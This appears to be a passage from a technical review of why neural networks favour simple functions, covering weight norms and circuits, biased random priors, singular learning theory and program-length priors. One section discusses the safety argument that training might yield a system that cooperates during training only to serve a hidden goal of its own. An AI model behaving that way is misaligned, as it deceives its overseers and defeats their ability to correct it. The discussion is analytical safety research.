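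The argument leaves out higher-order effects, so the proof needs a more conservative measure, R(θ). For each layer, R multiplies the entries of |W||V| by the largest values that can enter the layer and by a bound on how strongly the network's output responds to the layer's output, then adds them up. It raises each layer's total to the power 2/3, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power 3/2. R_lin is at most twice R.

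Allowing an output error of up to ε prevents a network with a small weighted norm from hiding a long string in the digits of one weight, as the fixed grid did for looped networks. To read out a million coin tosses stored in one weight, a network has to amplify the last digit by a factor of about 2^1,000,000. This makes the output extremely sensitive to that weight, so the weighted norm is enormous. Digits that change the output by no more than ε can be dropped.

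### The gap between network and circuit

The theorem compares two quantities. The circuit norm M(f, γ) is the largest value of [ε^γ · C(f, ε)]^(1/γ) over all errors ε. The network norm Q(f, ω) is the largest value of [ε^(ω−1) · R(ε)]^(1/ω), where R(ε) is the smallest R(θ) among networks of any size that stay within ε of f on every input. For any ω > 1 and any small s > 0,

M(f, 2ω + s) + H(f, 1/ω) ≲ Q(f, ω) ≲ M′(f, ω − s) + H(f, 1/(ω − s))

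Here ≲ omits constants that depend on the exponents and on the numbers of inputs and outputs. M′ is a stricter version of M that limits the largest error instead of the average one and adds a penalty for depth. H measures how abruptly f changes, and is needed because a small R(θ) forces the function to be continuous. A circuit can compare a number with a threshold using few gates, but the output jumps at the threshold, so Q is infinite for this function.

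The two sides differ by a factor of two in the exponent, so translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size. Suppose ω is 3 and the tolerated error ε is 0.01. Ignoring constants and s, a circuit with a million (100³) gates gives a network with R(θ) of about 10,000 (100²). Pruning this network is only guaranteed to give a circuit of R²/ε² gates, which is 10¹². If one function's smallest circuit has a million gates and another's has ten million, the first function could therefore still have the larger weighted norm.

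Jacot suspects that the full gap arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. The guarantee improves for a chain of smooth functions. If each step has d inputs and k derivatives, the best possible rate is d/k and the network achieves (d + 3)/k. With d = 10 and k = 2, these rates are 5 and 6.5, while the general theorem guarantees only 10.

The proof first approximates an average of many functions by running the circuits for a random sample of them. Coarse approximations need only small circuits, so the construction samples many of these, then adds a few fine corrections, which need larger circuits. When γ is greater than 2, the circuit norm of a sum is at most a constant times the sum of the individual norms, however many functions there are. Since a layer is a sum of neurons and each neuron has a small circuit, this gives a circuit for every layer. The limits on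 sensitivity keep the errors from growing as they pass through later layers.

For the other direction, the construction turns a circuit into a network. With 1 for true and −1 for false, NOT is a change of sign, AND is the minimum of two numbers and OR is the maximum. A few ReLU neurons are enough for each:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)  and  max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

Each operation passes one of its inputs on unchanged, so errors do not grow. The circuit accepts only binary numbers, so the network finds the grid points around a real-valued input, runs the circuit at each and takes a weighted average of the outputs. Increasingly accurate circuits then add smaller and smaller corrections.

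Ordinary weight decay ignores the sensitivity factor, so none of this shows that it favours small circuits. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) computes the smallest weights of deep linear ResNets under the plain 2-norm, and finds a preference intermediate between low rank and a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. With suitable settings, this implies that deep nonlinear ResNets favour functions that can pass their input through few dimensions, but such functions need not have small circuits. Jacot also leaves open whether gradient descent minimises the weighted norm.

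### Floating-point arithmetic

Real hardware rounds the intermediate values as well as the weights. In *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023) translated networks in which every number is in floating point into Boolean programs, which are sets of rules that each update one bit from the current values of others. For a fixed number format and a fixed set of activation functions, a network with N nodes and L connections becomes a program of size proportional to N + L. They also translated programs into networks, with the number of nodes proportional to the size of the program.

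These results hold for networks with loops. Ahvonen and colleagues give a similar correspondence for feedforward networks, which have none. They count nodes and connections, so their correspondence avoids the squared gap in Jacot's theorem but does not bound a norm of real-valued weights. Because rounding is itself nonlinear, the correspondence holds even for networks whose activation function is the identity.

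### Short programs with large circuits

A small circuit always gives a fairly short program. Jacot counts at most (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T gates, so T · log₂(3T²) bits are enough to specify one. For 1,000 gates this is about 21,500 bits, plus a fixed program that evaluates circuits.

The reverse fails for any short program that repeats an operation many times. For example, a short program can compute the parity of an input of any length by keeping one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of the operation for each input after the first. Each copy computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which takes four gates, so the whole circuit uses 4(n − 1) gates for n inputs. A DNF formula is far longer still, because it cannot reuse intermediate results.

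| Inputs | Gates in the chain | Literals in the shortest DNF formula |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 448 |
| 20 | 76 | 10,485,760 |
| 100 | 396 | about 6 × 10³¹ |

Long addition behaves the same way. The rule for one column, including the carry, is short, but a circuit needs a copy of it for every column.

As a result, a penalty on non-zero weights can favour different functions in networks with and without loops. Suppose that two functions of a million inputs fit the training data equally well. One is parity, and the other checks whether the first 300,000 inputs match a pattern chosen by coin tosses. In a feedforward network with separate weights for every input, a single clause neuron can check the pattern with 300,000 non-zero weights, plus a bias and an output weight. Parity needs at least a million non-zero weights, because it depends on every input. The penalty therefore favours the pattern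 check in this network.

A looped network reverses the order. Parity needs only a small, fixed number of weights. The program for the pattern must contain nearly all of the pattern's 300,000 bits, and a constant-precision looped network needs thousands of non-zero weights to store them. Jacot describes the general case, in which minimal circuits do worse than minimal programs when a program's running time is much larger than its description length.

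### Where language models fall

An ordinary transformer shares its weights across positions, so it does not need more weights for a longer text, unlike the network in the feedforward example. But its number of layers is still fixed, and its computation of a single token is closer to a circuit than to a program.

Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, adds a loop. The model reads the tokens it has written and applies the same weights again to produce the next. For example, it could compute parity by writing down the parity so far after each bit. Musat cites several proofs that transformers with chain of thought can run any program, including some for constant-precision weights. These models belong with the looped networks if the length of their text is unlimited. Otherwise the whole computation unrolls into a finite circuit, although each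 shared weight still counts only once in the norm.

A model that can run any program using chain of thought does not necessarily have the same relation between weight norm and program length. Musat proves the theorem for a network that carries full vectors from pass to pass. Chain of thought carries forward only the tokens, apart from stored intermediate values that the model could recompute from them. The theorem may well hold for chain of thought too, but proving it would require a construction that stores and reads the program through tokens while adding as little to the weight norm.

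Looped language models apply a block of layers several times before they produce each token. If the number of passes is fixed at four, for example, the computation for each token is a circuit made of four copies of the block, with the block's weights counted only once. Such a model meets the theorem's conditions on looping only if the number of passes and the memory can both grow without limit.

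## The view that random weights already favour simple functions

Networks often generalise without weight decay, so a penalty on the weights can't fully explain why they generalise. Ard Louis's group at the University of Oxford looks for the bias in the parameter–function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. If many more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one, random weights are more likely to compute the simple one.

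### An upper bound on probability

Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input–output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f.

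The reason for the bound is that a likely output always has a short description. Given a program for the map, one can run it on every input, count how often each output occurs, and assign the shortest codewords to the most frequent outputs. A codeword for f then takes about −log₂ P(f) bits, so

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + (bits needed to describe the map) + constant

A function that comes up once in a thousand draws can therefore be described in only about ten bits more than the map itself. The bound is useful only if the map's description is short compared with that of f. Neural networks meet this condition, since a few lines of code specify an architecture and a distribution for its weights.

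But the bound is compatible with no bias. A map that copies 128-bit strings unchanged gives every string the same probability, 2^(−128), and no string violates the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that maps are biased. It only restricts the form of any bias, so they had to measure the bias.

### Counting functions of seven inputs

Their test network had seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one Boolean output. A function of seven Boolean inputs is a list of 128 output bits, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions. This network can express almost all of them. To estimate P(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to 10^10 random weight settings and counted how often each function came up.

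Some functions came up many times, which would have been practically impossible if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having probability 1/(r · ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r), a formula with no adjustable parameters. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws and the thousandth most common in about one in 89,000. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the formula implies that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, although the lowest frequency observable in a sample of 10^10 is 10^(−10).

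They used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression, as K̃. It rises with the number of pieces produced when the 128 bits are split, in order, into pieces that have not occurred earlier in the string. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean expression and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

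Counting does not work for larger networks, where almost every draw gives a different function. But as the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, the network approaches a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The probability of a set of labels can then be approximated without sampling. On ten images of handwritten digits, where counting still works, the two methods agreed closely. For a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the more probable labellings were again the simpler ones, meaning those with a smaller share of images close to a boundary between classes.

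### From the prior to trained networks

A biased prior helps only if it favours functions that fit the data. Let P(U) be the total prior probability of all functions that agree with m training examples. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomly drawn predictors, states that with probability at least 1 − r

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/r) ] / (m − 1)

where ε is the expected error of a function drawn from the prior among those that fit.

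The training labels take −log₂ P(U) bits in a code based on the prior, so the theorem's upper limit on the error for new examples is lower when the labels compress better. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated this limit for 10,000 examples from each of three image collections, with the ten classes merged into two.

| Images | Convolutional network, test error | Convolutional network, bound | Fully connected network, test error | Fully connected network, bound |
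|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound of 13.4% corresponds to about 2,060 bits for labels that take 10,000 bits without a model. For CIFAR-10, the bounds are close to the 50% error of guessing, so they guarantee almost nothing. Across the three collections, the bounds are still in the right order, and they rise as more labels are randomised.

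The theorem assumes a random draw from the functions that fit, whereas training follows gradients. To see how much this matters, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network many times and counted how often training produced each function that fits the training data. They used Adam and a variant of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero training error. With some scatter, the frequencies were close to the probabilities from Bayesian sampling, which they estimated with a Gaussian process. They called the evidence promising but said the question needs much more work.

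If the agreement holds generally, any simplicity in trained networks comes mainly from the map rather than the optimiser. Mingard reports that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but also studies where the approximation breaks down. It breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that their internal representations change substantially during training. The infinitely wide networks behind the Gaussian-process estimates don't learn features in this sense, so the evidence is strongest for the networks least like those used in practice.

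### Larger initial weights weaken the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025), Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis varied the spread of the random initial weights to examine how strong the bias has to be. A small spread puts the network in an ordered regime, where the layers make different inputs more alike, and a large spread puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard gives the exponent as a = 1 in the ordered regime and a < 1 in the chaotic regime, where networks generalised poorly.

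A small drop in a matters because there are so many complicated functions. The number of functions with complexity K roughly doubles with each extra bit. If each has probability 2^(−aK), all the functions at complexity K together have probability proportional to

2^K · 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1 the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. With a = 0.9, a single function of complexity 100 is 2^72 times less likely than one of complexity 20, but the functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times more likely than those of complexity 20. A random draw will then usually give a complicated function, even though each simple function is more likely than each complicated one.

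In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the choice of weight distribution made very little difference to the probabilities of different functions in ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Mingard analyses an extreme case, a chaotic tanh network of infinite depth, where the prior over functions is uniform and there is no simplicity bias. The bias therefore depends on the combination of architecture and initial weights.

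### A stand-in for program length

The universal prior favours functions with short programs, whereas these experiments measured compressibility. Lempel–Ziv complexity detects repetition but misses most other regularities. For example, a long run of binary digits of π has a short program, but its Lempel–Ziv complexity is about that of a random string. The difference can't be tested properly on 128-bit strings, because changing the universal machine can shift a string's Kolmogorov complexity by more than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that Lempel–Ziv complexity is not fundamental, and they leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

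A universal prior must also give every function with a program of K bits a probability of at least 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. The bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues is only an upper bound, so a prior can satisfy it and still give a function with a short program little probability. For example, parity has a very short rule, and the second half of its list of 128 outputs is the first half inverted, yet random weights in Mingard's ternary networks rarely produced it.

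A prior can follow Zipf's law without favouring simple functions. Mingard finds the law in the priors of many architectures, proves that a prior of this shape is necessary for efficient learning, and shows that Solomonoff's prior has the same shape asymptotically. But the law only describes how quickly probability falls from the most likely function to the least likely. If we randomly reassigned the same probabilities among the functions, the curve would be identical, but the prior would no longer favour simple functions.

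### Random networks that fit the data

A lower bound does exist for functions that a small network can compute. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) consider a large "student" network and a narrow "teacher" network of the same depth, which generates the correct labels. Every weight in both networks takes one of Q values, including zero, so a weight holds log₂ Q bits. The learning procedure, called guess and check, redraws all the student's weights uniformly at random until the student classifies every training example correctly.

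Let τ be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess and check needs at most about 1/τ draws on average, because a student that copies the teacher always passes. So the procedure in effect chooses from about 1/τ candidates, all independent of the training data. A candidate with an error of ε or more classifies N examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any of these candidates is both bad and successful is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/τ. The full proof also has to deal with the random number of draws, and it gives a sufficient sample size of

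N = [ ln(1/τ) + 3 ln(2/r) ] / ε

for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − r. The size of the student enters only through τ.

In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's neurons and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of these spare neurons can take any value. With 100 inputs, ten teacher neurons and 1,000 student neurons, matching the teacher this way fixes 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights and leaves the other 99,000 free. Each fixed weight has the right value with probability 1/Q, so τ is at least Q^(−2,000).

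The table applies the formula with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05. The last column shows what the sample size would be if all of the student's weights counted.

| Student neurons | Bits per weight | Fixed weights | Sufficient examples | Examples if every weight counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 27,800 | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 111,000 | 5.6 million |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2,000 | 444,000 | 22.4 million |
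| 10,000 | 2 | 11,000 | 153,000 | 14.0 million |

The number of bits matters because the proof counts only exact copies of the teacher. At 32 bits, a copy has to match about nine decimal digits of each fixed weight, although a slightly different value would often work as well. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for real-valued weights, in which the student only has to come within an angle of the teacher that depends on how far the data lie from the teacher's decision boundaries. On generic random data, this distance was close to the limits of numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for quantised weights.

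In deeper networks, each copied neuron must also have zero weights from every spare neuron in the layer below, so the number of fixed weights grows with the teacher's width times the student's. A scaling factor on each neuron, which common normalisation methods provide, reduces this number. Setting the factor to zero switches off the neuron, so widening the student adds only two fixed parameters per neuron.

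Buzaglo and colleagues compare random sampling with a rule that picks the network with the fewest non-zero weights. The guarantee for that rule doesn't depend on the student's size, but it has an extra logarithmic factor for the positions of the weights, as Musat's theorem does. Random sampling has the better guarantee if the student is not too wide. Known guarantees based on the 2-norm don't depend on width either, but in this setting they grow exponentially with depth.

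The theorem can explain real performance only if a small enough teacher exists. For the bound to give ResNet18, a standard image classifier, an error of 30% on ImageNet, the teacher must be one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights of two bits each. For ResNet50 and an error of 25%, the teacher must be one twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 weights. These teachers would have to label ImageNet perfectly, which no network of any size has done. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that such a network might exist even if training could not find it. They also extend the theorem to imperfect teachers, but the required sample size then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

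Direct experiments are possible only on a tiny scale, because guess and check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen training examples. Buzaglo and colleagues cite work by Chiang and colleagues in which the method generalised about as well as SGD.

### A prior on small weights

The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues measures simplicity by the size of a narrow network of fixed depth. A prior over looped networks could in principle measure program length, and in the May version of his paper Musat claimed that weight decay supplies one. Corollary 7 of that version takes the Gaussian prior that corresponds to the penalty, adds it up over all networks that print a string s, and places the total P(s) between two limits:

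2^(−K(s) − c₁) < P(s) < 2^(−K(s) / (c₂ log K(s)))

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The abstract describes the result as a match with Solomonoff's prior "up to a polynomial factor".

This is wrong if "polynomial factor" has its usual meaning of a factor polynomial in K. For K = 1,000,000, a factor of K³ is about 2^60. Ignoring the constants, the corollary allows P(s) to be anywhere between 2^(−1,000,000) and 2^(−50,000), so it could exceed the universal prior by a factor of 2^950,000. The paper's conclusion instead refers to a factor polynomial in 2^K. This is correct but nearly uninformative, since even a prior that gave s a probability of 1 would differ from 2^(−K) only by a factor of 2^K. It would be accurate to say that the exponents agree up to a logarithmic factor. Like the May bounds on the norm, that still allows a string with a much longer program to be favoured over one with a shorter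 program.

The proof of the upper limit has a more basic problem. Adding idle neurons to a network that prints s, and connecting two of them with one non-zero weight, does not change the output. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and the prior assigns the same positive value to each resulting network, so the sum over all networks that print s is infinite. The proof treats this sum as a geometric series with shrinking terms, but the number of networks grows faster than the prior falls.

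In the November version Musat shows that a prior proportional to 2^(−cN(f)) cannot be normalised either, whatever the constant c. This prior avoids idle neurons by counting each function f once, at its smallest norm N(f). There are roughly 2^K functions with programs of about K bits, and by the main theorem each has a neural complexity of about K / log₂ K in units of the smallest weight. For K = 1,000,000 and c = 1, there are 2^1,000,000 functions with a prior weight of about 2^(−50,000) each, or 2^950,000 in total, and the total keeps growing with K. A larger c only delays this growth to larger K, because log₂ K eventually exceeds any constant. The theorem about smallest norms still holds, because a penalty can have a minimum without being the logarithm of a probability distribution.

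### Proposition 14

The November version also considers priors that draw every weight independently from the same distribution. Proposition 14 covers a sequence of ever larger looped networks and separates the case where the expected number of non-zero weights, μ, stays finite from the case where it grows without limit.

If μ, the average number of non-zero weights, stays finite as the network grows, a large network will almost certainly neither emit a symbol nor halt. Emitting a symbol requires some coordinate of the internal state to have both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output. Suppose a network has d = 10^9 weights, of which 1,000 are non-zero on average. Each weight is then non-zero with probability 10^(−6), and two particular weights are both non-zero with probability 10^(−12). There are at most 10^9 suitable pairs, so the chance that the network emits anything,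 on any input, is at most 0.1%. The same limit applies to halting. The chance that the network does either is therefore at most 2μ²/d, or 0.2% here, and it tends to zero as d grows. For this network, the bound is informative only when μ is below about 22,000.

If μ grows without limit, the probability that the weight norm stays below any fixed value tends to zero. This is a weaker result, because it concerns the norm of the network drawn and not the smallest norm of any network that computes the same function. A large random network may still compute a simple function if most of its weights are redundant. For example, under the uniform prior of Buzaglo and colleagues with two bits per weight, three quarters of the weights are non-zero on average, yet functions with narrow teachers get a large share of the probability. Ordinary random initialisation also makes nearly every weight non-zero.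 Proposition 14 therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence from fixed-depth networks.

Musat leaves open whether some prior with infinite expected norm approximates the universal prior on looped networks. He also leaves open whether a prior over architectures does, where the size of the network is drawn at random before its weights. The universal prior works somewhat like this, since it covers programs of every length. One can construct such a prior artificially by giving each network a probability of 2 to the power of minus its description length in the row-by-row code. No one has shown that a prior in common use behaves this way.

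### Whether program-length arguments apply to networks

Some arguments about AI safety depend on whether training favours short programs. They concern the possibility that training produces a system that behaves well in training only because this serves a goal of its own. In one version, a program that pursues a simple goal and works out that it should cooperate for now may be shorter than one that contains a faithful description of what its designers want. Many different goals would also give a system a reason to cooperate. If training resembles a draw from the universal prior, such systems look likely.

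Critics object that deep learning adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. They therefore consider Solomonoff's prior inapplicable, along with similar priors that favour small circuits or fast programs, and think research on real networks is a better guide. They add that careless counting of functions leads to the absurd prediction that networks never generalise. If we know a Boolean function's output for 100 of its 128 possible inputs, 2^28 functions fit, and on average they get half of the remaining outputs right.

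Defenders reply that the analysis doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior in particular, and that one can easily restrict it to algorithms of a fixed size. They think one should count the ways of implementing a function rather than the functions themselves. Critics doubt that a fixed-length version of Solomonoff's prior makes sense, because the prior is defined by differences in length.

The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues supports the defenders on this point. All settings of the student's weights have the same length in bits and the same probability, but functions with narrow teachers still get more of the total probability because they leave more weights free. A fixed size therefore doesn't rule out a simplicity bias. But the bias in that theorem favours functions that need few weights in a network of a given depth. Parity shows that this can rank functions very differently from program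 length, so the critics are right that conclusions about short programs don't carry over automatically.

A safety argument of this kind would have to compare the share of weight settings that implement a system with a hidden goal to the share that implement the intended behaviour, in the architecture used. No such estimate appears to exist. The argument would also have to assume that training finds each kind of setting roughly in proportion to its share, which is doubtful for some functions. For example, random weights will occasionally contain a hard-coded pseudorandom function, but gradient descent has almost no chance of finding one because partial progress towards it doesn't reduce the loss.

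## The view that simplicity is tolerance to error in the weights

Buzaglo and colleagues counted only exact copies of the teacher. Counting approximate copies as well leads to another definition of simplicity, in which a solution is simple if its loss stays low when its weights are specified at low precision. The precision needed then depends on the data, because smaller errors in the weights become detectable with more examples.

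### Flat minima and rescaling

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima should generalise better because they take less information to describe. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces this argument to their paper and to Hinton and van Camp's earlier work on coding noisy weights. If a weight between −1 and 1 can be off by 0.05 in either direction without harm, 20 values cover the range and the weight takes 4.3 bits. If it can be off by only a thousandth as much, it takes 14.3 bits.

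Flatness can change when the function doesn't. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b computes b · ReLU(ax). If we multiply a by 100 and divide b by 100, the output stays the same for every input. With a = b = 1, an error of 0.01 in b changes the neuron's output by 1%. After the rescaling, b is 0.01, so the same error doubles the output or reduces it to zero. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses such symmetries to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharp minima, and concludes that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain generalisation.

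Measures corrected for one kind of rescaling can still change under other kinds, such as rescaling individual neurons. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to divide out these symmetries.

### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, looks at how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior probability that falls on weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

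V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines the learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m by this growth of volume. (This λ has nothing to do with the strength of weight decay, which usually has the same symbol.)

Rescaling affects c but not λ. Suppose the loss of the neuron above is (ab − 1)². The strip of good weights is about 71 times narrower around a = 100, b = 0.01 than around a = b = 1, which adds a fixed amount of about six bits. But the width of the strip is proportional to √ε in both places, so λ is 1/2 in both.

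The number of examples n determines the relevant ε. Over n examples, a weight setting with excess loss ε makes the data less probable by a factor of about e^(nε). When ε is below 1/n this factor is close to 1, and the data can hardly distinguish the setting from the best one. It is therefore enough to locate the region with excess loss below 1/n. If m is 1, this takes

−log₂ V(1/n) ≈ λ log₂ n bits

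plus a constant. The table works this out for one weight between −1 and 1 and a million examples.

| Loss | λ | Weights with excess loss below 10⁻⁶ | Share of the range | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | −0.032 to 0.032 | 3.2% | 5.0 |
| independent of w | 0 | all | 100% | 0 |

A hundred times more data would add 3.3 bits for w² and 1.7 bits for w⁴. Both losses have their only minimum at zero, so the set of perfect solutions doesn't determine the learning coefficient λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates the same point with two losses that have the same zeros but different learning coefficients.

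The multiplicity m matters when sets of solutions cross. If a neuron with weights a and b in a linear network should contribute nothing, its loss is proportional to (ab)². The solutions are the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Here λ is 1/2, as for w², but m is 2. With a million examples, 0.79% of the square of possible weights is good enough, so locating a solution takes 7 bits instead of the 10 needed for w².

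In a regular model, every weight has an independent effect on the predictions, and λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are singular because their weights can be changed in many ways without affecting the function, and their λ is less than half the number of weights.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

A Bayesian learner averages over all weights instead of choosing one setting. The probability it gives to the whole dataset is the average, over the prior, of the probability under each setting. The negative logarithm of this average is the free energy Fₙ. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give Watanabe's formula as

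Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term

where Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss on the n examples at the best weights w₀. Divided by ln 2, the first term is the number of bits for the data given the best weights, and the second is the cost of locating those weights. The formula therefore has the shape of a two-part code, although the learner never selects a single model.

The same formula holds for a small region around each solution, with a local learning coefficient for that region. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) uses it to compare solutions. Suppose two solutions fit equally well and have coefficients of 10 and 12. With a million examples (n = 10⁶), the region around the first has about n², or 10¹², times the posterior probability of the region around the second, ignoring constant factors.

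With little data, a solution that fits worse can still be more probable. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.001 per example but its coefficient is lower by 5. Its penalty for fit is then 0.001n larger and its penalty for complexity is 5 ln n smaller, so it remains more probable until n reaches about 55,000. After that, the posterior favours the solution that fits better.

The formula describes Bayesian learning with many independent examples from one distribution. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is a central open question whether the formula also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

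### Programs that survive misreading

Some researchers argue that the learning coefficient differs from program length. The standard results that connect Bayesian learning to description length assume regular models, so they don't cover neural networks. The coefficient also depends on the data distribution, and tolerance to errors lowers it but can make a program longer. These researchers therefore advise caution about predictions that treat a network's simplicity bias as a bias towards short programs.

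Their example is a universal machine that reads a program from a tape and sometimes misreads a symbol. The probabilities of each kind of misreading are continuous parameters, and an ordinary program is a point where they are all zero. Programs are therefore points in a continuous space, where a loss and a learning coefficient can be defined.

Let w be the probability of misreading a particular symbol. Murfet and Troiani mix a little noise into the true answers and the predictions, which makes the excess loss roughly proportional to the square of the probability of a wrong output. If one misreading can make the output wrong, that probability is proportional to w and the loss to w². If the machine can correct one misreading, it takes two to make the output wrong, so the loss is proportional to w⁴ or a higher power. With a million examples, the symbol then requires at most 5 bits instead of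 10. A symbol that the machine never uses requires no bits, so there is still some preference for short programs.

More generally, if a program corrects up to C errors among d possible ones, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

A program can correct errors by running a calculation three times and taking a majority vote. In this model the machine rereads the program on every run and makes new errors, so three runs need only one copy of the calculation. The program still gets longer, because it needs instructions for repeating the calculation and taking the vote. For 100 possible errors that each affect the output independently, λ is 50 without the vote and at most 25 with it.

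That figure assumes no errors in the voting instructions themselves. In the September 2026 version, Murfet and Troiani prove the bound only for a chosen set of errors, with every other symbol read perfectly, and do not claim it for the full space. One obstacle is that no later step can correct an error in the machine's last write.

They also work through a complete small machine that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. It has six rules with five possible misreadings each, or 30 in total. For the six strings of one or two letters, 24 of these misreadings never change the answer when only one occurs at a time. If only these 24 can occur, their combined coefficient is at most 6, compared with 12 for 24 independent parameters. In the full space, the loss curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions.

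Two programs for the same function can have different learning coefficients, so the posterior can prefer one implementation to another. K is the same for both because it depends only on the function. The learning coefficient also has no counterpart to the invariance theorem for K. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a universal machine that looks up part of a program's result in a table instead of running that part, which hides the part's structure.

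Nobody knows whether training neural networks favours this kind of error correction. A possible example in transformers is the backup head, an attention head that takes over when another is disabled.

### Unused code and unused weights

The two kinds of simplicity have a common source. The online discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* concerns a prior that treats all programs up to some large length as equally likely. Suppose every program has exactly T bits. A calculation that needs only k of them leaves T − k bits that can take any value, so about 2^(T−k) of the 2^T programs perform it. Its share is about 2^(−k), as under the universal prior, although no program is penalised for its length. One participant objected that long programs can also contain unused code, but the length limit leaves less room for it.

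Weights that can vary without affecting the output play the same part in a network. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, turned this analogy into an error bound. He considers a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the weights of a network that predicts yes-or-no labels. Let w\* be any setting of the weights. Let C be −log₂ of the share of weights whose log-probabilities, in bits, agree with those of w\* to within ε on every possible input. Over N labels,

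learner's total expected loss ≤ C + Nε + total expected loss of w\*

The proof starts from the probability that the learner gives to all the labels, which is an average over the prior. Counting only the contribution from weights that agree with w\* cannot increase this average. Each of these weights gives the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives them. The average is therefore at least the prior probability of these weights, times 2^(−Nε), times the probability that w\* gives the labels. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum above.

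For example, suppose that a fraction 2^(−5,000) of the possible weight settings agree with a good predictor to within 0.001 bits per label. Over a million labels, the learner then loses at most 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000 bits more than this predictor, or 0.006 bits per label.

Unlike Watanabe's formula, the bound doesn't require independent examples from one distribution. It still holds if a classifier trained on animals outdoors later has to label animals indoors. In return, the weights must agree with w\* on every input instead of on average over the training distribution. If w\* gives the true probabilities, this stricter condition can only raise the number of bits. (Bushnaq writes at one point that the number would tend to be smaller, which appears to be a slip.)

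Bushnaq proves a matching bound for a learner that uses programs with limited time and memory, with C replaced by the length of the shortest program for a good predictor. He then asks whether each kind of learner can do nearly as well as the other, with a fixed overhead. He expects that a learner over programs can do nearly as well as one over networks, since a computer can simulate a network. The reverse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He tried to prove the reverse for transformers with chain of thought, but unused weights kept interfering with the simulated program, and the overhead was more than one bit per program bit.

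Musat's construction doesn't remove this difficulty. Most of its weights are exactly zero and add nothing to the norm. But under a uniform prior, a weight that has to stay close to zero takes as many bits to specify as any other weight that needs the same precision.

### An upper bound on the universal prior

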